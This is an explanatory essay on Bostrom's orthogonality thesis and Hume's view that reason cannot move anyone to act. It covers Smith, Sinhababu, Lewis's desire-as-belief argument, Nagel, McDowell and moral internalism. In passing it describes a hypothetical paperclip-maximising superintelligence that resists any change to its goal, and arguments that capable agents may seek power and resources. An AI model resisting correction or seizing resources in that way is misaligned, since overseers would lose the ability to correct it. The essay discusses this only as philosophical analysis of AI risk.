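# The Orthogonality Thesis and Hume's Separation of Reason and Desire

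## What the thesis says and the argument it is meant to block

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence places almost no limit on an agent's ultimate aims, so a mind far more intelligent than any human could devote itself to something pointless or monstrous. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in 2012. Writers who worry about advanced AI rely on it to reject the comforting thought that a machine wise enough to outwit people would also be wise enough to treat them decently.

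The orthogonality thesis is related to an older idea from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. A person uses reason to work out how to get what she wants, but her desires don't come from reason. Philosophers have disputed this ever since, and much of the debate bears on Bostrom's thesis.

### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for a possible agent. He writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, points out that "orthogonal" has its statistical sense here, in which two properties are orthogonal if they can vary independently.

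Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This instrumental sense, which applies whatever the agent's ends are, is narrower than what many people mean by the word. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, gives the example of someone who greatly desires to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational, because they assess the desire as well as the planning. Economists generally do not, provided that the person's preferences are consistent and he acts on them. Bostrom is closer to the economists, except that he also requires the agent to be good at getting what it wants. He chose the narrow sense because he wants to predict what a machine would do, and a machine that plans very well could do a great deal of damage whether or not a philosopher would call it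 rational.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with drivers, who have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel at some point. The orthogonality thesis is only about final goals. Bostrom also expects different agents to have similar instrumental goals, since survival and resources help with almost any final goal, but he defends that as a separate thesis.

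The standard example of a strange final goal is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goal system, and it would resist any attempt to change the goal. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The 2012 paper adds a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates decimals of pi indefinitely.

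Bostrom also wrote in the 2003 paper that a superintelligence would do ethics better than humans, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. The paperclip maximiser therefore need not be ignorant of morality. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung makes this point against critics who think that good general reasoning must bring good moral reasoning with it. He grants that they may be right, but argues that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, and that a machine could write excellent ethics papers without caring about what it ought to do.

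Humans don't fit this picture well. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that people have competing drives and ideals, that it is often unclear what a person's top goal is, and that there may not be one. The thesis is easiest to understand for an agent with explicitly specified goals, and he imagined that a superintelligence might be such an agent.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, and Bostrom lists some. A very simple mind cannot hold a very complex goal, because complex goals take up memory. For a goal to count as the agent's own, it may also have to connect with how the agent makes decisions, which takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

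Bostrom treats these caveats as minor, and for his purposes they mostly are, since he is concerned with very intelligent agents and the memory limit applies to very simple ones. Danaher nonetheless suggests that if some goals are incompatible with low intelligence, others may be incompatible with high intelligence. Bostrom's caveats don't settle that question, but the memory limit gives no reason why a large mind could not hold a simple goal. Anyone who thinks that great intelligence excludes the paperclip goal has to supply a different reason.

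### What is possible and what is likely

The thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that almost any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not mean anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article on the AI Alignment Forum, more explicitly gives the claim the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that", where the agent can be any mind that could be designed. A single example would be enough to show that a given goal can be paired with a given level of intelligence.

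Yudkowsky also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient. He imagines rich aliens offering humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and on the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips could be at least as good at it. The only difficulty is in the task itself, so the strong form does not cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Neither form is a forecast of what engineers will build.

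Critics of the thesis often argue against a forecast anyway. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that uses science fiction to test and improve robot behaviour, concludes that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense. It presents this as a challenge to the thesis because it makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. The scenario may be unlikely, but the thesis claims only that such an agent is possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios "highly unrealistic" on the grounds that intelligence and values are not separate in evolved creatures, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That could be entirely right about organisms, but it would refute the thesis only if every possible intelligence had to share this feature.

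Supporters shift in the other direction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of defending the modest claim about possibility and then arguing as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, which would make a well-behaved AI very improbable. The accusation has some merit. In the conclusion of his 2012 paper, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. He may be right, but this is an engineering claim that needs its own evidence. *Instrumental Convergence* separates the claim about possibility from the claim about practice. It holds that a superintelligence could in principle have any ultimate goal, and it further claims that current methods can in practice produce a wide variety of goals that researchers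 struggle to predict or shape.

The thesis is a claim about possibility, so it cannot show that AI is dangerous, but it can defeat an argument that danger is impossible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it in roughly this modest way. Skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal. If most possible goals would also give an agent a reason to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident, before deploying a very capable system, that it won't. Given this use, one critic seems too harsh in objecting, in the discussion of a LessWrong post called *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, that a thesis which gives no probabilities is useless.

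### Four terms from moral philosophy

Bostrom wanted to block the argument that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs with it, and that those beliefs might necessarily produce certain motives. The full argument uses some terms from moral philosophy.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. According to a realist, if it is wrong to kick a dog for fun, it would still be wrong in a town where everybody enjoyed watching.

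The Humean theory of motivation is the view that belief never moves an agent to act without a separate desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who believes that an antibiotic will cure a certain infection. A Humean will say that even if she knows she has the infection, she won't take the pill unless she wants something that taking it would bring, such as getting well. Humeans think moral beliefs also need a separate desire to motivate action.

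Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. If internalism is true, a man who concludes that he ought to keep his promise to help a friend move house must have some motivation to go, even if he stays in bed. If he has none, an internalist will usually conclude that he did not really make the judgement or did not understand it.

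Motivational externalists deny this. Two neighbours may agree that giving to famine relief is a duty, yet one writes a cheque while the other feels no inclination to give. An externalist can accept that the second neighbour means what he says. An amoralist is someone who understands moral claims but is not moved by them at all, and philosophers disagree about whether such a person could exist.

The Humean theory and externalism are easy to confuse. The Humean theory is about whether a belief can move someone without the help of a desire, while externalism is about whether someone can make a moral judgement without being at all motivated to act on it. A Humean can be an internalist, for instance by holding that a moral judgement expresses a desire rather than a belief. A Humean can also be a moral realist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Michael Smith and Peter Railton as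 examples.

### The argument from moral knowledge

With these terms in hand, the argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
3. Learning them would motivate the agent to act on them.
4. That motivation would prevail over the agent's other goals.

If all four are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent acts well, and there could be no superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Somewhere on its way to superintelligence the machine would discover that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips, and it would stop. (The argument also takes for granted that the moral truth is one that humans would welcome. Danaher notes that the comfort on offer depends on what the moral truth really is.)

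Versions of this argument have circulated for as long as the thesis has. Danaher set one out in numbered steps in 2012 as the motivating-belief objection. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström discussed moral realism as one of several possible weak points in Bostrom's theory. More recently, *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This version depends heavily on the phrase "genuine moral agent". The same paper grants that moral agents can break moral rules, and that praise and blame make sense only because they can. But premise 4 may fail for an AI that can know the rules and break them.

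Because the thesis is about possibility, the premises have to hold for every possible agent of sufficient intelligence. It isn't enough that most intelligent agents would be moved by moral truths. The argument also needs all four premises, so the thesis survives it if any one of them is false. But surviving this argument doesn't show that the thesis is true. Danaher complains that Bostrom offers no formal argument for the thesis and mostly defends it against objections, and some objections don't depend on these premises.

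Philosophers' support for the premises is uneven. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65% of metaethicists, the specialists in the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, which is roughly premise 1. Premise 3 usually rests on internalism, which 41% of the same group favoured and 45% opposed. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would favour both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower. The survey did not cover premise 2, but Bostrom's 2003 remark about superintelligent moral thinking lends it some conditional support, and Danaher regards accurate beliefs as part of intelligence.

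Premise 4 looks weakest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, apparently all contemporary philosophers reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides other motivation. Even internalists accept that a person can judge an act right, feel motivated to do it, and still do something else because of a stronger desire. Danaher, however, suspects that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they motivate very strongly, because a moral belief seems to give a decisive reason to act.

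Humeans attack premise 3. They can grant that there are moral truths and that the paperclip maximiser learns every one of them. It would then use its moral beliefs as it uses its beliefs about the melting point of steel, consulting them whenever they help it make paperclips. They would not turn it away from its goal unless it already had some desire they could serve, such as a desire to do what is right. Bostrom cites Hume for this reply, though he denies that the thesis depends on it.

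## Hume's argument that reason alone cannot move us, and its modern defenders

In Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In Book 3, he uses that conclusion to argue that morality does not come from reason. These arguments establish less of the orthogonality thesis than people tend to assume.

### Reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume attacks the old view that a virtuous person is someone whose reason has subdued his passions. By "passions" he means desires as well as emotions such as anger and fear. He sets out to prove that reason alone never motivates an action and never opposes a passion.

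Hume held that people reason in two ways. They compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and they work out from experience what causes what. Arithmetic does not move anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he cared nothing about debts or money, the total would make no difference to what he did. Arithmetic affects action only by improving people's judgements about causes and effects.

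Causal reasoning does change what people do, but Hume argues that it does so only by redirecting desires and aversions they already have. On his account, when people are drawn to something or averse to it, the feeling spreads to whatever they discover is connected with it. Suppose a woman who dreads headaches learns that red wine gives her headaches. Her aversion spreads to the wine, and she stops drinking it. If she were indifferent to headaches, she would go on drinking. Hume writes that it can "never in the least concern us" to know that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both.

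Hume's second conclusion is that reason can't hold back a desire. Only an opposing impulse can do that, and any such impulse could have caused an action by itself if the desire had been absent. Since reason can't cause an action by itself, it can't supply that impulse. When a man says that his reason restrained his anger, some other passion must have done it. Here Hume writes that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions".

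Hume then adds a separate argument about what passions are. A belief represents the world and is true if it does so accurately, but a passion, he claims, represents nothing. When he is angry, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high". Only representations can contradict one another, so no passion can contradict the truth. Hume allows a passion to be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief about what exists, or when the person chooses means that won't work, and even then the mistake is in the belief. If he longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious and someone convinces him that it isn't, the longing stops.

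Hume thinks reason can criticise a preference only when it rests on false beliefs or bad planning. It is therefore not contrary to reason, he says, to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. He isn't recommending either preference, and he could still call the first one wicked, because he thinks people condemn things out of feeling. His point is that someone could have such a preference without getting any fact wrong, and the same would be true of a well-informed paperclip maximiser.

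Hume's remark about being five foot high is the weakest part of this argument. Anger is normally anger at somebody, and a desire for an apple is about an apple, whereas being tall isn't about anything. Hume could more safely have said that a desire doesn't represent its object as already being the case, which is what most modern Humeans say. His first argument assumes that people reason only by comparing ideas and tracing causes. Anyone who thinks people can also reason about what is worth wanting will reject that assumption, as the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard does.

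### Morality, and the passage about "is" and "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume applies the result to morality. He argues that moral opinions influence what people do, because a sense of duty often governs them and the thought that an act would be unjust often deters them. Since reason alone has no such influence, he concludes that people don't get morality from reason.

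Hume also tries to fill the gap in the earlier argument by showing that there is no moral fact to discover by reason. He argues that if we discover by reason that murdering a parent is wrong, we must discover either a relation or a matter of fact. He says it can't be a relation, because a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak stands in the same relations to it as a parricide does to his parent, and nobody blames the sapling. To show that it isn't a matter of fact either, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. Readers will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but they won't find the vice until they look inward and find their own disapproval.

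Hume's oak example isn't very convincing. The obvious reply is that the murderer chose to kill and the tree did not. Hume answers that the choice only causes the relations and doesn't change them, but a moral realist has no reason to ignore that cause.

Hume's famous passage about "is" and "ought" comes in the last paragraph of the same section, as an observation he "cannot forbear adding". He notices that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and then move without explanation to statements about what ought to be. He finds it inconceivable that the second kind could be deduced from the first, and thinks the writers should explain the step.

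Hume's passage on "is" and "ought" concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, while his argument about motivation concerns what gets people to act. People often confuse the two, but someone could accept either without the other. A philosopher might agree that no "ought" follows from any "is" and still think that people grasp some moral truths directly and are moved by them without any desire. Or a student might follow a valid proof that she ought to give to famine relief and still not be moved to give.

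Hume's point about "ought" and his argument about motivation bear on different premises of the argument from moral knowledge. If Hume is right about "ought", a machine can't deduce morality from physics, which makes it harder to see how it would learn moral truths (premise 2). It might learn them in some other way, and only the argument about motivation bears on whether they would then move it (premise 3).

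A less famous passage in the same section comes closer to Bostrom's concerns. Hume's opponents held that right and wrong are the same for every rational being and bind even God. He replies that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". His opponents would have to prove that this knowledge necessarily affects the will in every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ. Hume thinks they cannot prove this, because people learn what causes what only from experience and shouldn't extend such conclusions beyond it. This is a good reply to someone who claims to know that moral truth would move every superintelligence, but by itself it shows only that nobody has proved the connection, not that some mind lacks it.

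### What Hume thought people want

Hume did not think human goals vary freely. He lists instincts "originally implanted in our natures", including benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children. These are often calm passions, which people barely feel and so mistake for reason. A father who gets up at night to feed a baby may feel little but tiredness and say he is only being sensible. Hume would say he is moved by kindness to children. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume gives a large role to sympathy, by which he means people's tendency to pick up one another's feelings.

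It would therefore be misleading to call the orthogonality thesis Hume's own view. He held that people's ends come from their nature rather than their reason, and that human nature includes a good deal of benevolence. The thesis is about minds of any nature. It extends Hume's view naturally, because if reason doesn't supply benevolence, a mind that starts with none won't acquire it by reasoning. But the extension also assumes that a very intelligent mind could start with none, which Hume had no occasion to defend.

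He also gave reason more influence than the word "slave" suggests. In the Book 3 section, he allows that reason can excite a passion by informing someone that a suitable object for it exists. Reading about a famine, for example, may give a woman a new desire to help people she had never heard of. Hume's view requires only that she was already the sort of person such news would affect.

### Smith's argument from direction of fit

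Modern Humeans needed a better argument than the claim that passions represent nothing. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) defended Hume with the idea of direction of fit, which philosophers often explain with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. A desire is like the man's list, because he changes what is in his basket if it doesn't match the list, while a belief is like the detective's record, which she corrects if it doesn't match the basket.

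Smith replaced the metaphor with a claim about how belief and desire behave. In the passage that Bromwich quotes, he locates the difference in how each state depends on "a perception that not *p*". If *p* is "the door is shut", someone who believes it will tend to lose the belief on seeing the door open, while someone who wants the door shut will tend to go on wanting it, and to get up and shut it. Desire in this sense need not involve any feeling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet's desire for a yellow mango consists in her being disposed to do whatever she thinks will get her one, such as going to the fridge or the shop, or asking a friend.

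The argument then has three premises. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. To have a goal is to be disposed to make the world match it. To desire something is to have that disposition. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire, and she uses her beliefs to work out how to satisfy it.

Smith's argument concerns only reasons in the sense of what actually moves a person to act, whether or not they justify the act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone standing on another person's foot. He has a reason to get off, in the sense that he should, but he stays because he wants to hurt the other person and believes that standing there does so.

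Smith's account of belief and desire faces counterexamples. A mother may go on believing that her son is innocent after watching film of him robbing a shop, and some people stop wanting a thing as soon as they see that they don't have it. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, argues that the distinction is normative and concerns how beliefs and desires ought to respond. This accounts for the mother, since she ought to give up her belief. It helps Smith less, because his conclusion is about what actually gets people to act. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, dismisses the whole idea as irrelevant.

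A bigger problem is that the argument may prove too little, because a person can accept all of it and still think that reasoning gives people new desires. Even if Smith is right that a desire is present whenever someone acts, his opponent can say that the desire was there because the person believed the act was right. In a reply the same year, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit complained that Smith had neither highlighted the central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour. Smith's later views support this complaint, since looking back in 2024 he still thought that Hume was right about motivation but also defended a form of moral rationalism.

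### Sinhababu's stronger version

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, tries to rule this out by adding a second claim. His first claim, much like Smith's, is that nobody acts without a desire, and that a desire together with a belief about means is enough. His second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among the premises. If people could reason their way to new desires without one, he says, reason would seem to be passion's master rather than its slave.

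He defends this theory by arguing that it explains human behaviour better than its rivals. Besides producing actions, desires make people pleased when they learn they are more likely to get what they want, and displeased when they learn the opposite. Desires also direct attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie rather than the grain of the table. They grow stronger when a person sees or vividly imagines what she wants. They come in two kinds: positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, and aversions, which bring relief or anxiety.

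Sinhababu uses these features to answer supposed counterexamples. One old objection is that acting from duty doesn't feel like doing what one wants. But it may feel a lot like acting on an aversion, even if it usually doesn't feel like satisfying a positive desire. A man who hates breaking promises will be uneasy at the thought of breaking one and relieved when he has kept it.

Stephen Darwall's case is harder for a Humean to explain. His character Roberta, who has had a comfortable upbringing, sees a film about the suffering of textile workers, is shocked, and gives up some of her time to support a boycott. Darwall thinks she need not have had any earlier desire that explains this. A Humean can answer that she had always wanted people not to suffer, that the film made the suffering vivid, and that someone with that desire would be expected to feel dismay.

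Critics may suspect that Humeans will always find a hidden desire when they need one. The suspicion is reasonable, because philosophers often use "desire" in a technical sense for any mental state that motivates, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes. If the word means no more than that, the Humean theory is true by definition. Sinhababu's list of desire's features makes his version easier to refute. If Roberta had joined the boycott without feeling any dismay or particularly noticing the workers in the film, he would have to explain how a desire had moved her. But the two sides disagree about whether she had the desire all along or her new belief produced it, and she would have felt much the same either way.

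Sinhababu also limits his theory to human beings and thinks it is not a necessary truth, whereas some Humeans think every possible agent must fit their theory. So neither of the two best-known modern defences rules out that reasoning could produce new desires in a non-human agent. Smith's argument, if it works, applies to anything that has goals but allows reasoning to produce new desires, while Sinhababu rules this out only for humans.

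The limited version may be enough for Bostrom, because his thesis is only about what is possible. If human beings can't reason their way to new desires without starting from old ones, then minds of that kind exist. Bostrom would still have to show that such a mind could be far more intelligent than a human and could start out with very different desires.

### Lewis's result against desire as belief

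David Lewis approached the question through decision theory, the mathematical theory of how a rational agent's beliefs, desires and choices are related. *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999) starts with a case that an opponent of Hume might raise. Your department has to choose between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Your belief seems to have overridden your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that your desire to hire the best candidate is still a desire even though it gives you no pleasure.

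The opponent may then say that this cold desire just is the belief that hiring Meane would be good, or at least that a rational person can't have one without the other. Either claim would contradict Hume, who denied that any belief rationally requires a desire (Hájek and Pettit 2004, *Desire Beyond Belief*). Lewis turned the suggestion into an equation and tried to refute it.

Let A be some claim, such as "the council will build the bridge", and let A° be the claim that A would be good. Write C for a person's credence, meaning how strongly she believes something on a scale from 0 to 1, and V for how much she wants it, on the same scale. The proposal is then

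V(A) = C(A°).

If she is 70% sure that the bridge would be good, she wants it to degree 0.7. If this equation is to express a necessary connection between belief and desire, it must still hold as she learns more.

Lewis also relies on invariance, the principle that learning that A is true doesn't change V(A). V measures how good the person takes it to be for A to be true, which can stay the same even if they stop wanting A once they have it. In the standard theory, V(A) is an average of the values of all the ways in which A might come true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Learning A doesn't change those weights, so V(A) stays the same as long as the person's basic values do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz derives invariance from the standard theory in this way.

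Now suppose she learns A. Her credence in A° becomes C(A°|A), her credence in A° given A. By the equation, this is how much she now wants the bridge. By invariance, she wants it exactly as much as before. So C(A°|A) must equal C(A°), which means her opinion about whether the bridge would be good must be independent of whether the council builds it.

Her credences may well satisfy this condition at the start. Suppose she thinks the four combinations of A and A° are equally likely. A friend who has seen all the papers then tells her that at least one of the two claims is true, without saying which. She rules out the combination in which both are false and spreads her credence evenly over the other three.

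| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| A and A° both true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, A° false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, A° true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A and A° both false | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence in A° | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence in A° given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before the friend spoke, her credence in A° and her credence in A° given A were both 1/2. Afterwards, her credence in A° is 2/3, because A° is true in two of the three remaining cases. Her credence in A° given A is still 1/2, because A° is true in one of the two remaining cases where A is true.

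The equation implies that she should now want the bridge to degree 2/3, but only to degree 1/2 if she then learns that the council will definitely build it. Invariance rules out this change. Yet she has been rational throughout, adjusting her credences to the evidence in the standard way. Lewis concluded that the equation must be rejected. Hájek and Pettit point out that its two sides can differ greatly, so it doesn't help to say that they are only roughly equal or proportional.

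How much she wants the bridge depends on what she expects if the council builds it. The friend's news eliminated a case in which there is no bridge, so it didn't change how much she wants one. But her overall credence in A° also takes in the cases without a bridge, and the news raised it, so the two are no longer equal as the equation requires.

### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, repaired the equation by making desire match the conditional credence, V(A) = C(A°|A). In the example, this gives 1/2 before and after the friend speaks, and again when she learns that the bridge is coming.

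Lewis's answer to Price shows that his result does little to support the orthogonality thesis. According to *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017), Lewis distinguished two ways of opposing Hume. A moderate opponent thinks that a rational person's beliefs fix her desires, but allows that two equally rational people with the same evidence and the same starting credences might want different things. A strong opponent rules this out and thinks that all rational people want the same ultimate good. Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to the strong view. He did not try to refute that view, and even called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic".

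Only the strong view would trouble Bostrom. If every rational agent with the same evidence wanted the same objective good, a rational superintelligence could not want only paperclips. Bostrom could still say that his paperclip maximiser is intelligent without being rational in this demanding sense, but Lewis's mathematics would not help him.

Campbell's own objection starts from H, the claim that something good is the case. A rational person is certain that it would be good for H to be true. Campbell combines this with Lewis's equation and the standard averaging rule to derive that the person's credence in A° must always equal her credence in H given A. If so, the table is misleading, because A and A° are not separate claims that she can combine freely. This may not help Hume's opponents, because Lewis had argued in earlier work that no claim can have a credence that always matches a conditional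 credence in this way. If he was right, the equation fails after all. Campbell accepts that Lewis could say this, though he notes that the earlier work is controversial.

Hájek and Pettit instead question the proof's assumption that A° stays the same claim while the person's credences change. They suggest that "good" may be indexical, like "here", which picks out different places depending on where the speaker is. If "the bridge would be good" means "I approve of the bridge", then a change in the person's state of mind can change which claim A° is, and the proof's assumption fails. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, since nothing would then make A° a claim about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that being easy doesn't make the reply wrong. They also offer less subjective versions, such as one in which the right act for a person is the act that promotes the most good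 by her own estimate of the chances. But reading "good" as "what I approve of" provides no argument against the orthogonality thesis, because a machine that approves only of paperclips would call paperclips good, want them accordingly, and satisfy the equation.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate factual claims from evaluative ones. They show that the equation and invariance are compatible if a person's factual and evaluative beliefs are independent and she learns only facts. "A or A°" mixes a fact with a value, so learning it doesn't count as learning a fact. The restriction seems a bit artificial, since a friend's advice often mixes the two. Bradley and List add that invariance is no longer plausible where facts and values are correlated. Their example is an athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, and so would prefer athletic merit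 to depend on the high jump. If she learned that she was going to run a fast 100 metres, she might prefer it to depend on the 100 metres instead. In that case learning a fact has changed how she ranks entire possible worlds, and Schwarz's derivation of invariance assumes that this doesn't happen.

The most sensible reply may be Broome's, in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991). He thinks that neither side needs Lewis's equation, and that both should accept that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. Lewis's result is a good reason to give up the equation, but not much of a reason to think that beliefs about what is good can't move people.

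### Nagel, McDowell and states that are both belief and desire

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel granted that whenever someone acts on purpose, we can truly say that she wanted to. He didn't think this supported Hume. Some desires, such as hunger, come over people. People reach other desires by deliberating, and then whatever convinced them explains both the desire and the action. Such a desire is real, but it results from their seeing a reason to act, so it can't be what gave them the reason.

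Nagel's main example is prudence. Suppose a woman learns in July that her employer will send her to northern Norway in January. She isn't cold, but she knows she will want a warm coat then, so she buys one now. On Nagel's view, she needs no extra desire in July for her comfort in January. She only needs to recognise that she is the person who will be cold in Norway, and that January is as real as July.

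A Humean will say that she does have such a desire, and that Hume's calm passions were meant for this sort of case. Nagel responds by asking about someone who lacks it. This person foresees months of misery, could easily prevent it, and does nothing. If prudence depends on a desire he lacks, he is making no mistake. Hume accepted this. Right after the remark about the finger, he says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own "acknowledg'd lesser good" to the greater. This is harder to accept than the remark about the finger, because the man knows he will suffer for his choice.

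Nagel may well be right about prudence, but prudence wouldn't make a machine kind. A paperclip maximiser that took its own future seriously would just make better plans for producing paperclips. The threat to the orthogonality thesis comes from the next stage of Nagel's argument, where he claims that anyone who recognises that other people are as real as she is has a reason to help them, whatever she wants. That is a much bigger step, because a person who neglects her own future will have to live through the consequences herself, but she won't have to live through what happens to a stranger she ignores.

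In papers published in 1978 and 1979, John McDowell used the case of a virtuous person to challenge the Humean view. If two guests at a party both know that a third is shy, but only one goes over to talk to her, Humeans say that the two have the same beliefs and that only the one who goes over has a kindly desire. McDowell denies that their beliefs are the same. On his account, the kind guest sees what it is like to be shy in that room, and sees it as something that calls for a response, which is enough to explain why he goes over. To say that he wanted to help her is only to record that he saw the situation that way. Other attractions, such as an amusing conversation by the window, don't tempt him.

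McDowell's view is a serious challenge to Humeans, who often cite pairs of people who agree about everything and differ only in what they want. McDowell can always reply that the unmoved person has missed something. Humeans object that this reply is too convenient, since the only sign that he has missed it may be that he isn't moved. Even if McDowell is right, the consequences for a superintelligence are unclear. A machine could lack the kind guest's way of seeing the room and still predict, better than anyone there, who would blush and who would leave early. That machine would be highly intelligent by Bostrom's standard.

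Some philosophers go further and propose a "besire", a single mental state that is both a belief and a desire. *Towards a Procedural Deontology* defines it as a state with elements common to both. Smith's account leaves room for besires only if the belief and the desire have different contents. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person sees that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to persist, and no state can do both. But a woman might believe that it is right to keep her promise and, in the same state, be disposed to keep it. When she sees that she hasn't kept it yet, she has no reason to stop believing that keeping it is right.

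The more difficult objection to besires is that a person seems able to keep the belief and lose the motive. A man who falls into a deep depression may still believe, as firmly as ever, that he ought to visit his sick brother, but lose all inclination to go. If the belief and the motive had been one state, he could not have lost only the motive. A defender can reply that besires motivate only people in normal health, or that the man's belief has changed slightly. Either might be true of human beings, but it would take a separate argument to show that a machine that learned what humans call right would have to form besires about it, rather than ordinary beliefs it could use for any purpose.

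## Internalists, externalists and the person who knows what is right and does not care

The depressed man who no longer wants to visit his brother is ill, and internalists can make an exception for illness. They have more trouble with a healthy man who agrees that he ought to visit, has the afternoon free, and feels no inclination to go. If such a man is possible, a machine could presumably know what is right and be just as indifferent, and premise 3 of the argument from moral knowledge would fail.

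Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers have used the current labels to argue about the person who knows what is right and does not care. W. D. Falk raised the question in *"Ought" and Motivation* (1948), and William Frankena made "internalism" and "externalism" the usual names in *Obligation and Motivation in Recent Moral Philosophy* (1958). Frankena, who leaned towards externalism, pointed out that "a reason for acting" can mean what justifies an act or what moves a person to do it, and he thought internalists often shifted from one meaning to the other. He also doubted that any short argument would settle the dispute, and so far none has.

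### Williams's claim about reasons

Bernard Williams defended a different claim that is also called internalism. Motivational internalism is about what happens when someone judges that an act is right, while Williams's reasons internalism is about what it takes to have a reason, whether or not the person has made any judgement. On his view, someone has a reason to do something only if it connects with her "motivational set", which includes her loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as her desires.

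In one of Williams's examples, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because he wants gin. Better information and clearer thinking can therefore change what a person sees as her reasons, but the thinking has to start from something she already cares about.

Williams argued that if something is a reason for a person, she must be able to act on it, and so it must be able to move her. If, as Hume held, reasoning alone can't produce a motive, then a reason can move her only if she already has some motive for reasoning to work on. Anyone who thinks reasoning can produce new motives will reject this step. Williams accepted that his view has an uncomfortable consequence. He imagined a man who is cruel to his wife and cares about nothing that treating her better would serve. We can call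 him selfish and brutal, Williams thought, but we can't truthfully say that he has a reason to stop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* treats the two kinds of internalism as quite different issues. The cruel husband might sincerely judge that he ought to be kinder, and Williams's view does not settle whether that judgement would have to move him. A person can also judge an act right without concluding that she has a reason to do it. The entry describes someone who judges it right to keep a promise but draws no such conclusion, perhaps because she has never thought about how rightness and reasons are connected.

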